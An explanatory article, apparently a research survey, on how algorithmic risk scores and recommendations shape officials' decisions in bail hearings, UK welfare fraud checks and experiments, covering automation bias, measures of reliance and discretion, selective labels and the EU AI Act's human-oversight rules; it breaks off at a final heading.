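# Combining behavioural experiments and administrative data to study how algorithmic advice changes officials' decisions

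## Officials, algorithmic advice and the two disciplines that study them

Algorithmic decision support is software that gives a public official a prediction, a recommendation or a summary while the official keeps the final decision. Judges, welfare caseworkers, child protection workers and tax inspectors use it. Its effect on the public depends on its accuracy and on what officials do with its output. Behavioural scientists study what officials do through experiments on how people judge and choose, while data scientists and economists use administrative data, the records an agency keeps in the course of its work, such as case files, decisions and outcomes.

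A bail hearing in the American state of Kentucky is a typical case. After an arrest, a judge sets the conditions on which the defendant may leave jail before trial, usually within minutes. The legal aim is to set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. According to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), from June 2011 Kentucky judges received information about the alleged incident and the defendant, together with a risk level (low, moderate or high) for the chance that the defendant would miss court or face a new arrest. If the level was low or moderate, they also received a recommendation not to set money bail, which they were free to reject.

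The risk level is a prediction, and someone has to choose which recommendation to attach to it. Suppose the software estimates that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court. A legislature worried about crowded jails could attach "release without money bail" to that estimate, while one worried about missed hearings could attach a recommendation against such release.

### Four arrangements

Albright places the possible arrangements on a scale, from no reliance on an algorithm to complete reliance.

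| Arrangement | What the software supplies in a bail case | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | Nothing | The judge |
| Prediction only | A risk level | The judge |
| Prediction plus recommendation | A risk level and a suggested decision | The judge |
| Automatic rule | The decision itself | Whoever wrote the rule |

Research on algorithmic advice concerns the two middle rows. Much well-known statistical work compares the top row with the bottom one to test whether an algorithm alone would outperform judges alone. Albright points out that this is often the wrong comparison for policy, because humans usually keep the final decision after the software is introduced. Studies that keep the human in place have tended to group predictions and recommendations together as "the algorithm", although in Kentucky's records a recommendation appears to change decisions even where judges already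 had the prediction.

The software varies widely. The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 American counties use before trial, adds up whole-number weights for nine risk factors. COMPAS, a commercial product for the same purpose, uses hundreds of inputs and a model that outsiders cannot inspect. A judge may see much the same output from either.

### Two uses in British welfare

Welfare agencies use predictions to choose which claims their staff should check. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a predictive model on requests for advances, the early payments people can ask for while they wait for their first instalment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's official record of the tool, the software scores each request for fraud risk before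 payment and sends the high-risk ones to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines the request.

Unusually, the referral carries no risk rating, and DWP does not tell the employee that a model produced it. DWP also mixes in referrals from a randomly selected control group. The model therefore affects which cases employees open but gives them no score to defer to, although they may still guess that somebody found a referred case odd. Hiding the score also makes the model easier to evaluate. DWP counts a high-risk referral as correct when the employee refuses payment. If employees could see the score, they might refuse some payments because of it, which would make the model look better than it is. With the score hidden, DWP can compare refusals in the two groups, and it reports that the model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than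 the control sample. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP put the direct saving at less than £5 million over three years, from around 7,000 high-risk requests that staff rejected.

An algorithm's referrals can affect people even when an official makes the final decision. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model referred requests from non-UK nationals more often than those from UK nationals, but that staff rejected referred requests from both groups at equivalent rates. The extra referrals therefore led to more checks, and a median delay of one day for requests that staff approved, without a higher refusal rate among those referred. DWP decided to retrain the model. IMA (2026), the public body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, reports being assured by data it saw during discussions with DWP that nationality is not a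 risk factor in the model. A disparity can still arise if other inputs vary with nationality.

DWP is testing a newer model. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was trying out AI to identify Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. A month earlier, the department had said in an answer published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Both statements can be true, since these reviews check whether a claim is accurate and are separate from fraud investigations. How much the reviewers will know about why a claim reached them matters for any study of their decisions.

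### Discretion at street level

Discretion is an official's freedom, in law and in practice, to choose between permitted decisions. The standard account is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, which covers teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and others who meet the public directly. Lipsky argued that these people make policy as well as carry it out. Their rules are often vague or conflicting, their caseloads are too large for the time they have, and their superiors cannot watch each encounter. They cope by developing routines and shortcuts, which together become the policy that the public experiences, even where they differ from the statute.

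Lipsky's account gives two reasons to expect that software will change decisions in ways its designers did not plan. An overloaded official may use a recommendation as a shortcut and adopt it without much thought. Following the recommendation also gives officials some protection from blame, because a judge who followed it in releasing a defendant can share the blame with whoever designed it if the defendant commits a crime. On the other hand, officials who have spent years working around rules can also work around a risk score.

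Whether less discretion is a good thing depends on how officials use it. They use it to act on private information, meaning facts available to them but not to the algorithm, such as a relative's offer in court to house the defendant. They can also use it to favour people they like, or to treat identical cases differently from one day to the next. Knowing only that officials follow the algorithm more often is not enough to tell which of these uses has declined.

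When software takes over officials' work, discretion over individual cases passes to the people who design the system. The Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that large agencies were moving from street-level bureaucracy to "screen-level" bureaucracy, where a computer structures the official's work, and then to "system-level" bureaucracy, where it handles routine cases itself. In Kentucky, whoever decided that "moderate" risk should carry a lenient recommendation took over part of a choice that each judge had made separately.

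### Automation bias and its neighbours

The idea that people defer too much to machines comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots used the computers that had taken over much of the monitoring in modern cockpits. They defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people rely on the computer instead of checking other information themselves. They distinguished errors of commission, in which somebody follows a wrong prompt although other evidence contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which somebody misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

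In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a simulator study of 25 airline pilots. The display falsely indicated an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. About two thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that the simulator had never shown.

That study had no pilots flying without the automation, so it could not establish how many mistakes the automation had caused. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made that comparison in 1999, with students in a simplified flying task. Some students had only gauges, while others had the same gauges plus a mostly reliable computer aid that announced when they needed to act. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were fully reliable. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for students who had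 only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time.

A caseworker would make an omission error by closing a file because no alert appeared. This is harder to spot than a commission error because nobody complains about a missing alert.

Over-reliance and selective adherence are both related to automation bias but distinct from it. Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation in a case that the official would have decided correctly alone. Automation bias is a tendency in a person that may produce such decisions. A judge who agrees with a bad recommendation has not over-relied on it if the judge would have made the same mistake without it, which makes over-reliance hard to observe. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes. For example, a caseworker might accept a high fraud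 score for an immigrant but question the same score for someone else. An average over all the caseworker's decisions could hide this pattern and suggest sensible scepticism of the software.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who tested for selective adherence in experiments on public-sector decisions, have since set out a wider research agenda for public administration. It covers how officials process algorithmic advice and how citizens experience and respond to decisions made with it. They reject the view, popular with some behavioural economists, that algorithms cure human bias and inconsistency. Algorithms learn from human records and can reproduce the prejudices in them, and the officials who receive the advice have biases of their own. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe the evidence on deference in government as mixed. They also caution against treating a reassuring experiment as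 conclusive, because officials may come to trust a system after using it many times, and a single laboratory session cannot show whether they do.

### What each discipline brings

The strength of behavioural science is control. An experimenter can give two groups of caseworkers the same file, show a recommendation to one group chosen at random, and attribute any difference in their average decisions to the recommendation. The experimenter can also deliberately include a wrong recommendation, which no agency would willingly do to real claimants. But the files are often invented, the participants are often students or members of the public, and their decisions don't affect real cases. The experiment usually ends within an hour, without the pressure of a backlog, a supervisor or press coverage.

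Unlike laboratory experiments, administrative data cover thousands of decisions that working officials made over years, with real consequences. But the data seldom show what an official would have decided without the algorithm's advice. If a judge's decisions match the software's recommendations in nine cases out of ten, the judge may be deferring to the software, or both may be responding to the defendants' criminal records. Some outcomes are also missing. A defendant who stays in jail has no chance to miss a court date, so researchers cannot tell from the records whether detention was necessary. They call this the selective labels problem. Agencies also tend to introduce software everywhere at once, or first in the offices that want it, and either choice undermines the comparison between decisions made with and without it.

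The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation founded in 2010 and known for its randomised trials of public policy, made an early attempt to combine both sets of skills. In January 2017 it set up a data science team and gave it twelve months to meet its objectives or disband. One objective was to test the implications of its predictive models in trials. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Using Data Science in Policy* describes the first year's work. In one trial, students at King's College London received a text message encouraging them to attend a welcome fair. The message was either chosen at random or the one an algorithm predicted would suit them best. The algorithm's choices did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

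Another project was closer to the problem of advice. The team analysed the text of children's social care files to predict which cases marked for no further action would return within three months and lead to a child protection plan or to a child entering care. By flagging just under 6% of all cases, the model caught 45.6% of those that came back. The team was then building a digital tool to show these predictions to social workers, whom it described as "often rightly sceptical". The 45.6% measures how well the model sorts old files. It does not show whether social workers who saw the flags would have kept the right cases open. The King's College trial could not show this either, because no professional mediated between the algorithm and the students.

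### The legal duty of human oversight

Lawmakers have built assumptions about these officials into law. European data protection law restricts significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing, which pushes agencies towards the middle rows of the table. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including software that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits and software that helps judges interpret facts and law.

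Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output, and to stop the system. In addition, they must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on what the system produces, which the article calls automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

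None of this binds agencies yet. The rules for the uses described above were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing the late arrival of technical standards among other reasons. Under the amended *Article 113*, the high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers benefits and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

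Knowing about a bias does little to help people who cannot act on that knowledge. In a later study, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues trained participants about automation bias, which reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The American scholar Ben Green makes a broader argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 such policies. Green argues that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and their overrides often make matters worse. He also argues that the policies themselves do harm, since a nominal human check makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors onto frontline staff.

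One can accept much of this and still want a human in the process. An official can notice that a file belongs to the wrong person, or listen to a claimant's explanation. Much of the evidence on poor oversight also comes from experiments with lay people, who may behave differently from an experienced judge. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate at all and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as the policy assumes. The public would be able to review and reject the plan.

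## Measuring reliance and discretion

Green proposes requiring agencies to show that their staff can oversee an algorithm. To do this, an agency would need to measure how staff use the algorithm's advice, not just ask whether they trust it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. An official can distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it mainly because it tends to agree with them.

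### Five measures of reliance

| Measure | Formula | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Decisions that match the recommendation ÷ all decisions for which there was one | Case records with the recommendation logged |
| Override rate | Decisions that depart from the recommendation shown ÷ all decisions for which the official saw one | Case records with the recommendation logged |
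| Effect of showing the advice | Agreement rate when shown − agreement rate when withheld | Comparable cases with and without the advice, and a logged recommendation for both |
| Switching rate | First answers changed to match the recommendation ÷ first answers that differed from it | An unaided first answer |
| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate) | An unaided first estimate, as a number |

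When officials see every recommendation, the agreement and override rates add up to 100%. The agreement rate is also meaningful when they see none. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that an agency can run its software without showing officials the output, and store what it would have recommended. Without that record, nobody can tell how often officials would have agreed with the software on their own.

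The switching rate and the weight of advice come from the judge-advisor framework in psychology, where a "judge" is anyone who receives advice and must decide what to do with it. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers used the framework to study human advice long before they applied it to AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the switching rate, under the name "switch fraction", alongside the agreement rate. If a caseworker's first answer differs from the recommendation in 20 files and the caseworker changes five of those answers to match, the switching rate is 25%.

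The weight of advice is a suitable measure when officials give estimates on a scale. Suppose a social worker puts the chance that a family will need help again at 40%, sees a prediction of 70% and settles on 55%. The weight is (55 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40), or 0.5, because the social worker moved halfway towards the prediction. A weight of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. The weight is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice.

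Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first answer before showing the advice. In their normal work, officials seldom record one. Asking for it also changes the task, because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it more firmly than someone who saw the recommendation along with the file.

### Why agreement is not over-reliance

A hypothetical office decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases, each with a known right answer. The software's recommendation is right in 800 cases and wrong in 200.

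| | Matches when the recommendation is right (of 800) | Matches when it is wrong (of 200) | Agreement rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials without the advice | 620 | 80 | 70% | 740 |
| Officials with the advice | 670 | 110 | 78% | 760 |
| Recommendation alone | 800 | 200 | 100% | 800 |

With the advice, officials get 50 more of the 800 cases right and 30 more of the 200 wrong, so they get 20 more cases right overall. The advice therefore causes at least 30 new errors, even though it helps on balance. The number could be higher. If the recommendation made ten officials suspicious and they avoided a mistake they would have made alone, then 40 others must have erred by following the software.

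An auditor who had only the records of advised decisions would find 110 wrong recommendations that officials followed, and might call all of them over-reliance. In 80 of those cases, though, officials would probably have made the same mistake alone. Researchers disagree about how to count here. Assume that nobody moved away from the advice, and treat the unaided decisions as first answers. The example then yields three different rates of over-reliance:

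- 55%, or 110 of the 200 wrong recommendations. Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use this approach, which ignores what people would have done alone.
- 25%, or 30 of the 120 cases in which the recommendation was wrong and the official alone was right.
- 10%, or 30 of the 300 cases in which the first answer differed from the recommendation. This is the formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix.

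The 25% is the most revealing of these figures because it can be compared with how often officials accepted good advice. In 180 cases the official's own decision was wrong and the recommendation was right, and officials accepted the correction in 50 of them, or 28%. So they were barely more likely to accept good advice than bad. Accuracy rose mainly because the software was right more often than officials when the two disagreed, and much less because officials could tell when it was right.

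Minimising over-reliance isn't a sensible goal by itself either. Officials who copied every recommendation would over-rely in all 120 cases where they knew better, yet they would make 800 correct decisions instead of 760. Their under-reliance, or rejecting correct recommendations, would fall from 130 cases to none. Officials who could always tell which recommendations to reject would get all 1,000 cases right, since rejecting a wrong answer in a yes-or-no case means choosing the right one.

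### Classes of response

When an official receives algorithmic advice, researchers cannot observe what that official would have decided without it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, therefore define three possible decisions for each case: the one the person would make after a "no" recommendation, after a "yes" recommendation and after none at all. Only one of the three happens. Somebody who would decide the same way each time ignores the software, while somebody who would follow either recommendation complies with it. Others would do the opposite of whatever the software recommended, or would make the same decision after either recommendation but a different one without any. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that these last two patterns do not occur, on the grounds that sensible software rarely provokes them.

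Wang and Baiocchi adapt the scheme by holding the recommendation fixed and comparing only two decisions, with and without it. In the invented office, again assuming that nobody moves away from the advice, the classes have these sizes:

| Class | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would agree anyway | Agrees | Agrees | 700 |
| Changes to comply | Disagrees | Agrees | 80 |
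| Never complies | Disagrees | Disagrees | 220 |

Showing officials the advice raised their agreement with it from 70% to 78%, which accounts for the 80 changed decisions. All the gains and losses in accuracy come from these decisions. The advice improved 50 of them and worsened 30. The comparison gives the size of each class, but nobody can pick out the 80 from the 780 files in which an advised official agreed.

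The method also assumes that a recommendation affects the outcome only through the recorded decision. A judge who would release a defendant regardless of the risk score might still order weekly check-ins after seeing a high one. A study that recorded only "released" or "detained" would miss this effect. An official's class can also change with experience, so Wang and Baiocchi define it in relation to the official's past exposure to the software.

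McLaughlin and Spiess's experiment shows that an override rate can be misleading. They had 1,083 people each decide whether to hire 25 invented applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Every engineering applicant was good, as were 60% of those in sales and 40% of those in communications. One algorithm recommended the best decision it could make alone. Another gave the best advice for sales and communications applicants, on the assumption that people would hire the engineers anyway. Participants overrode the second algorithm more often (in 25.6% of decisions, against 19.7%) but got more decisions right with it (81.6%, against 76.2%). People without any algorithm got 69.5% right. The extra overrides were largely good uses of discretion, in which participants had information that the algorithm didn't.

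### Measures of discretion

Researchers most often measure discretion in case records by the spread in officials' decision rates on similar cases. If one judge releases 80% of defendants and another in the same courthouse releases 50% of a comparable group, the decision depends heavily on who makes it. After the court introduces a risk score, the two rates might move to 70% and 62%. The narrower gap means more uniform treatment, but it could also mean that a judge who used to ask good questions has stopped asking them. The spread can also miss disagreement, because two judges who each release 60% of defendants may be releasing different people.

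Researchers can also measure how much decisions depend on facts outside the score. They predict officials' decisions from the score alone, then add other recorded facts, such as a job or a fixed address, and see how much the prediction improves. The variation that remains unexplained is harder to interpret. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) divide the influences on a judge into recorded facts that the software also has, private information (such as a show of remorse or a gang tattoo), and noise (such as the judge's own tiredness). A statistical model of the records cannot separate private information from noise, so a judge who considers each defendant carefully may look as unpredictable as one who decides erratically.

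Too much predictability can also be a bad sign. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* draws on half a million American asylum decisions by 441 judges and proposes checking how well a model can predict a decision before the judge hears the case. If the prediction is very accurate, the hearing probably had little influence. Some early predictability is legitimate, since conditions in an applicant's home country matter to the claim and are known in advance.

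Written reasons offer more direct evidence. Where officials must explain an override, a researcher can sort the explanations by whether they cite a fact missing from the score, a mistake in its inputs, a different aim, or only a general phrase such as "professional judgement". Two people should sort the same sample independently to check that the categories are clear. Reasons for agreeing are worth reading too, since a caseworker who cites only the score may not have looked further. But officials usually write reasons after deciding, and for a supervisor or an appeal court, so they are likely to give the reason that is easiest to defend, which may not be the reason they decided as they did.

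### Selective labels

Reliance and discretion are easier to measure than to judge, because judging them requires knowing how cases would have turned out. Bail records lack that information for defendants who stayed in jail. The court file may even show that a detained person attended every hearing, but only because guards brought them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that earlier decisions censor the outcomes that a risk tool is meant to predict.

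Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of those released miss court. Nobody knows what the other 300 would have done, so if judges had released everyone, anywhere from 70 to 370 defendants could have missed court. Detained defendants might have behaved differently from released ones with the same criminal record, because judges may have detained them for something the record leaves out, such as a threat to flee. According to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), every method of filling in the missing outcomes rests on assumptions that nobody can verify.

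A more cautious approach is to report a range. If we assume that the detained defendants were at least as likely as the released ones to miss court, but no more than three times as likely, the range narrows to between 100 and 160 missed hearings. Readers can then see how much of the result depends on the assumption rather than the data. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods for calculating such bounds on a predictive tool's performance.

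Selective labels distort measures of over-reliance in one direction. When a judge follows a bad recommendation to release a defendant, court records may later show a missed hearing, but when a judge follows a bad recommendation to detain, they cannot show that the defendant would have turned up. DWP's count of successful fraud referrals has a similar gap, because refusing an advance produces no later evidence that the claimant was dishonest. Some designs reduce the problem. The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, provided a risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. Elsewhere, cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so researchers can use lenient judges' releases to observe how defendants behave when stricter judges would have detained them.

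### Omitted payoffs

Even with complete outcome data, researchers could not tell whether an override was a mistake, because the official may have been pursuing an aim that the score does not cover. Economists call this the omitted-payoff problem. Suppose a score predicts only missed hearings and puts a defendant's risk at 5%. The defendant is charged with assaulting their partner, and the judge orders detention because the partner is afraid. The judge has overridden good advice if the only aim is to prevent missed hearings, but the decision may have been right if the partner's safety also counts.

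Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list deterrence and retribution among the other considerations that judges may weigh. Retribution is a lawful aim in sentencing but not in bail decisions, yet the records of a judge who uses bail to punish somebody awaiting trial could look the same as those of a judge who is protecting a victim. This is one reason to read judges' written explanations alongside the numbers, and to check results against several outcomes, such as violent arrests as well as missed hearings.

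People can also share the same aims and give them different weights. McLaughlin and Spiess set out the standard rule for a yes-or-no decision with two kinds of error. Applied to bail, it says to detain when

predicted risk ≥ cost of a needless detention ÷ (cost of a needless detention + cost of a missed hearing).

If a needless detention and a mistaken release are equally bad, the risk threshold for detention is 50%. If a needless detention is four times as bad, the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. A defendant with a 60% risk should be detained under the first threshold and released under the second, even though everyone accepts the prediction. An official who overrides a recommendation may therefore accept the prediction and disagree only with the threshold that someone else built into the recommendation.

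### Who decides what was right

Any claim about over-reliance needs a benchmark for the correct decision. McLaughlin and Spiess had one in their hiring game because they invented the applicants and labelled each one good or bad, but real cases have no such label.

Recorded outcomes are the usual substitute, but they are often poor proxies. Courts are interested in offending, which criminal records measure only through arrests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points to evidence that the gap between the two is not random. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, describe how predictive policing can widen it. Software sends more officers to a district, where they make more arrests whatever the true level of crime, and those arrests appear to confirm the software's prediction. Officials who followed such a tool would score well against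 arrest records that the tool had helped to create.

Experts can supply a benchmark instead. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines recorded outcomes with expert decisions, using cases where experts are consistent with each other. One of its examples is a child-maltreatment hotline, where outcomes are visible only if a worker accepts the call for investigation. In simulations where outcomes were missing this way, the combined labels performed best in every setting except the one the method was known to handle badly. But consistent experts can all be wrong, and agreement that comes from a shared prejudice looks the same as any other agreement.

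The wording of the question put to experts also matters. *Judging facts, judging norms* distinguishes labels that record whether a fact is present from labels that record whether somebody broke a rule, and warns against substituting the first for the second. A panel could answer perfectly the factual question of whether a defendant will reoffend without having considered the normative question of whether the defendant should be in jail. Appeal rulings address the normative question, but only for people who appealed, which brings back a form of the selective labels problem.

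Some decisions have no benchmark that everyone would accept. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the legal correctness of an opinion and the right size of a damages award as examples. Researchers can still use all five measures in the first table and the spread between officials, since none of these requires a right answer. They can also test consistency by giving the same official the same file twice, some weeks apart, or two versions that differ only in a fact the law treats as irrelevant.

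Researchers can also plant clear errors, such as a bail recommendation based on another person's criminal record. That recommendation is wrong under any theory of bail, so an official who follows it has missed the error. The same approach works for AI-written summaries that contain no recommendation. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have few measures for these. The experimenter can remove a decisive fact from the summary, leave it in the full file, and count how many officials find it.

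## Controlled experiments with invented or past cases

To plant an error in a recommendation, a researcher has to control what the official sees. Vignette experiments make this possible because participants decide written cases whose features the researcher varies at random.

### How researchers build a vignette experiment

Invented case files let researchers fix every fact, including the right answer, as McLaughlin and Spiess did with their job applicants. Files from past cases are more realistic and have recorded outcomes. However, pretrial experiments usually include only defendants whom judges released, because of the selective labels problem.

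The researcher then randomises the advice. Many experiments vary two features at once, such as the source of the advice and the claimant's name, so that the researcher can measure the effect of each feature and whether one changes the effect of the other (an interaction). An experiment with two versions of each feature needs about four times as many participants to estimate the interaction as precisely as either effect alone.

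Comparing advice with no advice shows whether a recommendation affects decisions, but not whether it matters that the recommendation came from a computer. To test that, researchers can show everyone the same recommendation and tell some participants that it came from software and others that it came from human experts. However, this comparison would show no difference even if participants accepted every bad recommendation, whichever source they were told it came from.

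The case file also needs to include evidence that conflicts with the advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, argue that earlier experiments on criminal justice could not properly test automation bias because participants had no other evidence that contradicted the score.

Researchers often pay participants for accurate predictions. Under one common rule, pay is proportional to 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court can expect 79% of the maximum payment by answering 30%, 75% by answering 50% and 70% by answering 0%, so participants expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. The sums are small. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), an online experiment with pretrial cases,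 participants earned an average bonus of $2.31 for roughly 20 minutes' work.

### Three Dutch studies of teachers' contracts

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to imagine sitting on the board of a Dutch secondary school. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had. Everyone read that the score was 95% accurate.

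The scores and the written evaluations always conflicted. One teacher had the lowest score, a 4, but a positive or mixed written evaluation, while one of the others had the negative evaluation. Choosing to dismiss the teacher with the 4 counted as following the score. The scenario was based on Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithmic score despite a good reputation.

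The first two studies recruited Dutch citizens through a commercial panel. Lay people can be realistic participants here because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers. The third recruited civil servants from ministries, local government, the police and other bodies. The panel invited 3,294 people, and 41% completed the survey.

| Study | Participants | Followed the score when it came from an algorithm | Followed the score when it came from human experts |
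|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2, March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

None of the three studies found automation bias, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc defined as following an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In the first two, the differences were small and statistically insignificant, even when the samples were pooled. In the third, civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the human experts. The abstract's description of the third study as "supporting our prior findings as to automation bias" is easy to misread, because the earlier studies had found no such bias.

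Most participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation, whatever the source of the score. The score may have had almost no influence. In the first study, 11.2% of participants with algorithmic advice dismissed the teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation, nearly as many as dismissed the teacher with the lowest score. Without a group that saw no score, we cannot tell how many would have dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher anyway.

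The results do not rule out a modest bias. If 11.9% of participants follow the experts, the 95% confidence interval in the first study is consistent with about 7% to 18% following the algorithm.

### Selective adherence before and after a scandal

In the second and third studies, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch name, while others saw "El Amrani", a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. This part of the analysis covered only the 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent.

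Among the citizens, 12.3% dismissed the low-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret this as selective adherence. The result is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which they justify on the grounds that they registered the direction of the effect in advance. They had also expected algorithmic advice to make the pattern worse, because people might feel freer to act on prejudice when an apparently neutral number supported it, but they found no significant difference between the two sources of advice.

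The evidence for selective adherence to algorithms in particular is weaker than this summary suggests. The gap between the surnames was 6.7 percentage points when participants thought human experts had produced the score and one point when they thought an algorithm had, but the sample was too small to tell whether the gaps really differ. In addition, the Moroccan surname always went to the teacher with the lowest score, so participants who preferred to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher would have produced the same result without giving the score any extra weight.

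The civil servants did the opposite, dismissing the low-scoring teacher in 5.0% of cases when she had the Moroccan surname and in 8.3% when she had a Dutch one. They took the survey weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality as one of its inputs, to select benefit applications for manual checks. Officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them with dual nationality, and demanded repayments that sometimes reached tens of thousands of euros. One third of the civil servants mentioned the affair when asked for an example of algorithms in government.

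Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. One result supports the claim about wariness. Among the 498 civil servants unfamiliar with government algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the participants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced in a survey run by a government-owned organisation, or civil servants may differ from citizens in other ways. A sample of civil servants from before the scandal would have helped separate these explanations.

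### Lay people and real pretrial records

Other experiments used real defendants instead of invented teachers. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen gave 554 online workers short profiles drawn from American court records. Each participant read 25 profiles and predicted how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score.

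Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the score's. Green and Chen measured influence with a version of the weight of advice, using the average prediction of people who saw no score as the starting point. Scores that pointed towards higher risk had about a quarter more influence when the defendant was black, and scores that pointed towards lower risk had over a third more influence when the defendant was white.

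This is better evidence of selective adherence than the Dutch surname result, because it compares how far the same kind of advice moved predictions for each group. However, the participants were lay people, and they estimated risks rather than deciding whether to detain anyone.

In a 2021 experiment by Green and Chen, 2,140 lay participants decided either whether to release defendants before trial or whether to approve government loans for home improvements. The software supplied a risk score without a recommendation. The score improved participants' predictions, but it also changed how much weight they gave to risk when deciding. In the pretrial cases, they became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, they became more cautious, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. An agency that checked only the accuracy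 of predictions would have missed both effects.

Nina Grgić-Hlača, Christoph Engel and Krishna Gummadi found much less influence in three studies published in 2019. They asked lay participants to predict whether defendants from a COMPAS dataset would reoffend, with and without the software's prediction. The advice shifted participants' predictions only slightly, mainly towards predicting that defendants would not reoffend. Neither telling participants the true outcome after each case nor paying them for correct predictions made them follow the advice more. Paying them to follow the advice did, so they had not simply failed to notice it.

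The form of the answers may partly explain the contrast with Green and Chen. A score can raise someone's estimate of the risk from 30% to 40% without changing their view that the defendant will probably not reoffend.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* varied when participants received advice. All participants made a first prediction. One group then always saw the algorithm's score and could revise their answer. For another group, a second model decided whether to show the score, based on how likely the score was to be more accurate than the participant's prediction. This selective advice improved decisions more than advice on every case. Showing a score less often could therefore reduce over-reliance, but officials would have to record an answer first.

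### Judges, police officers and other professionals

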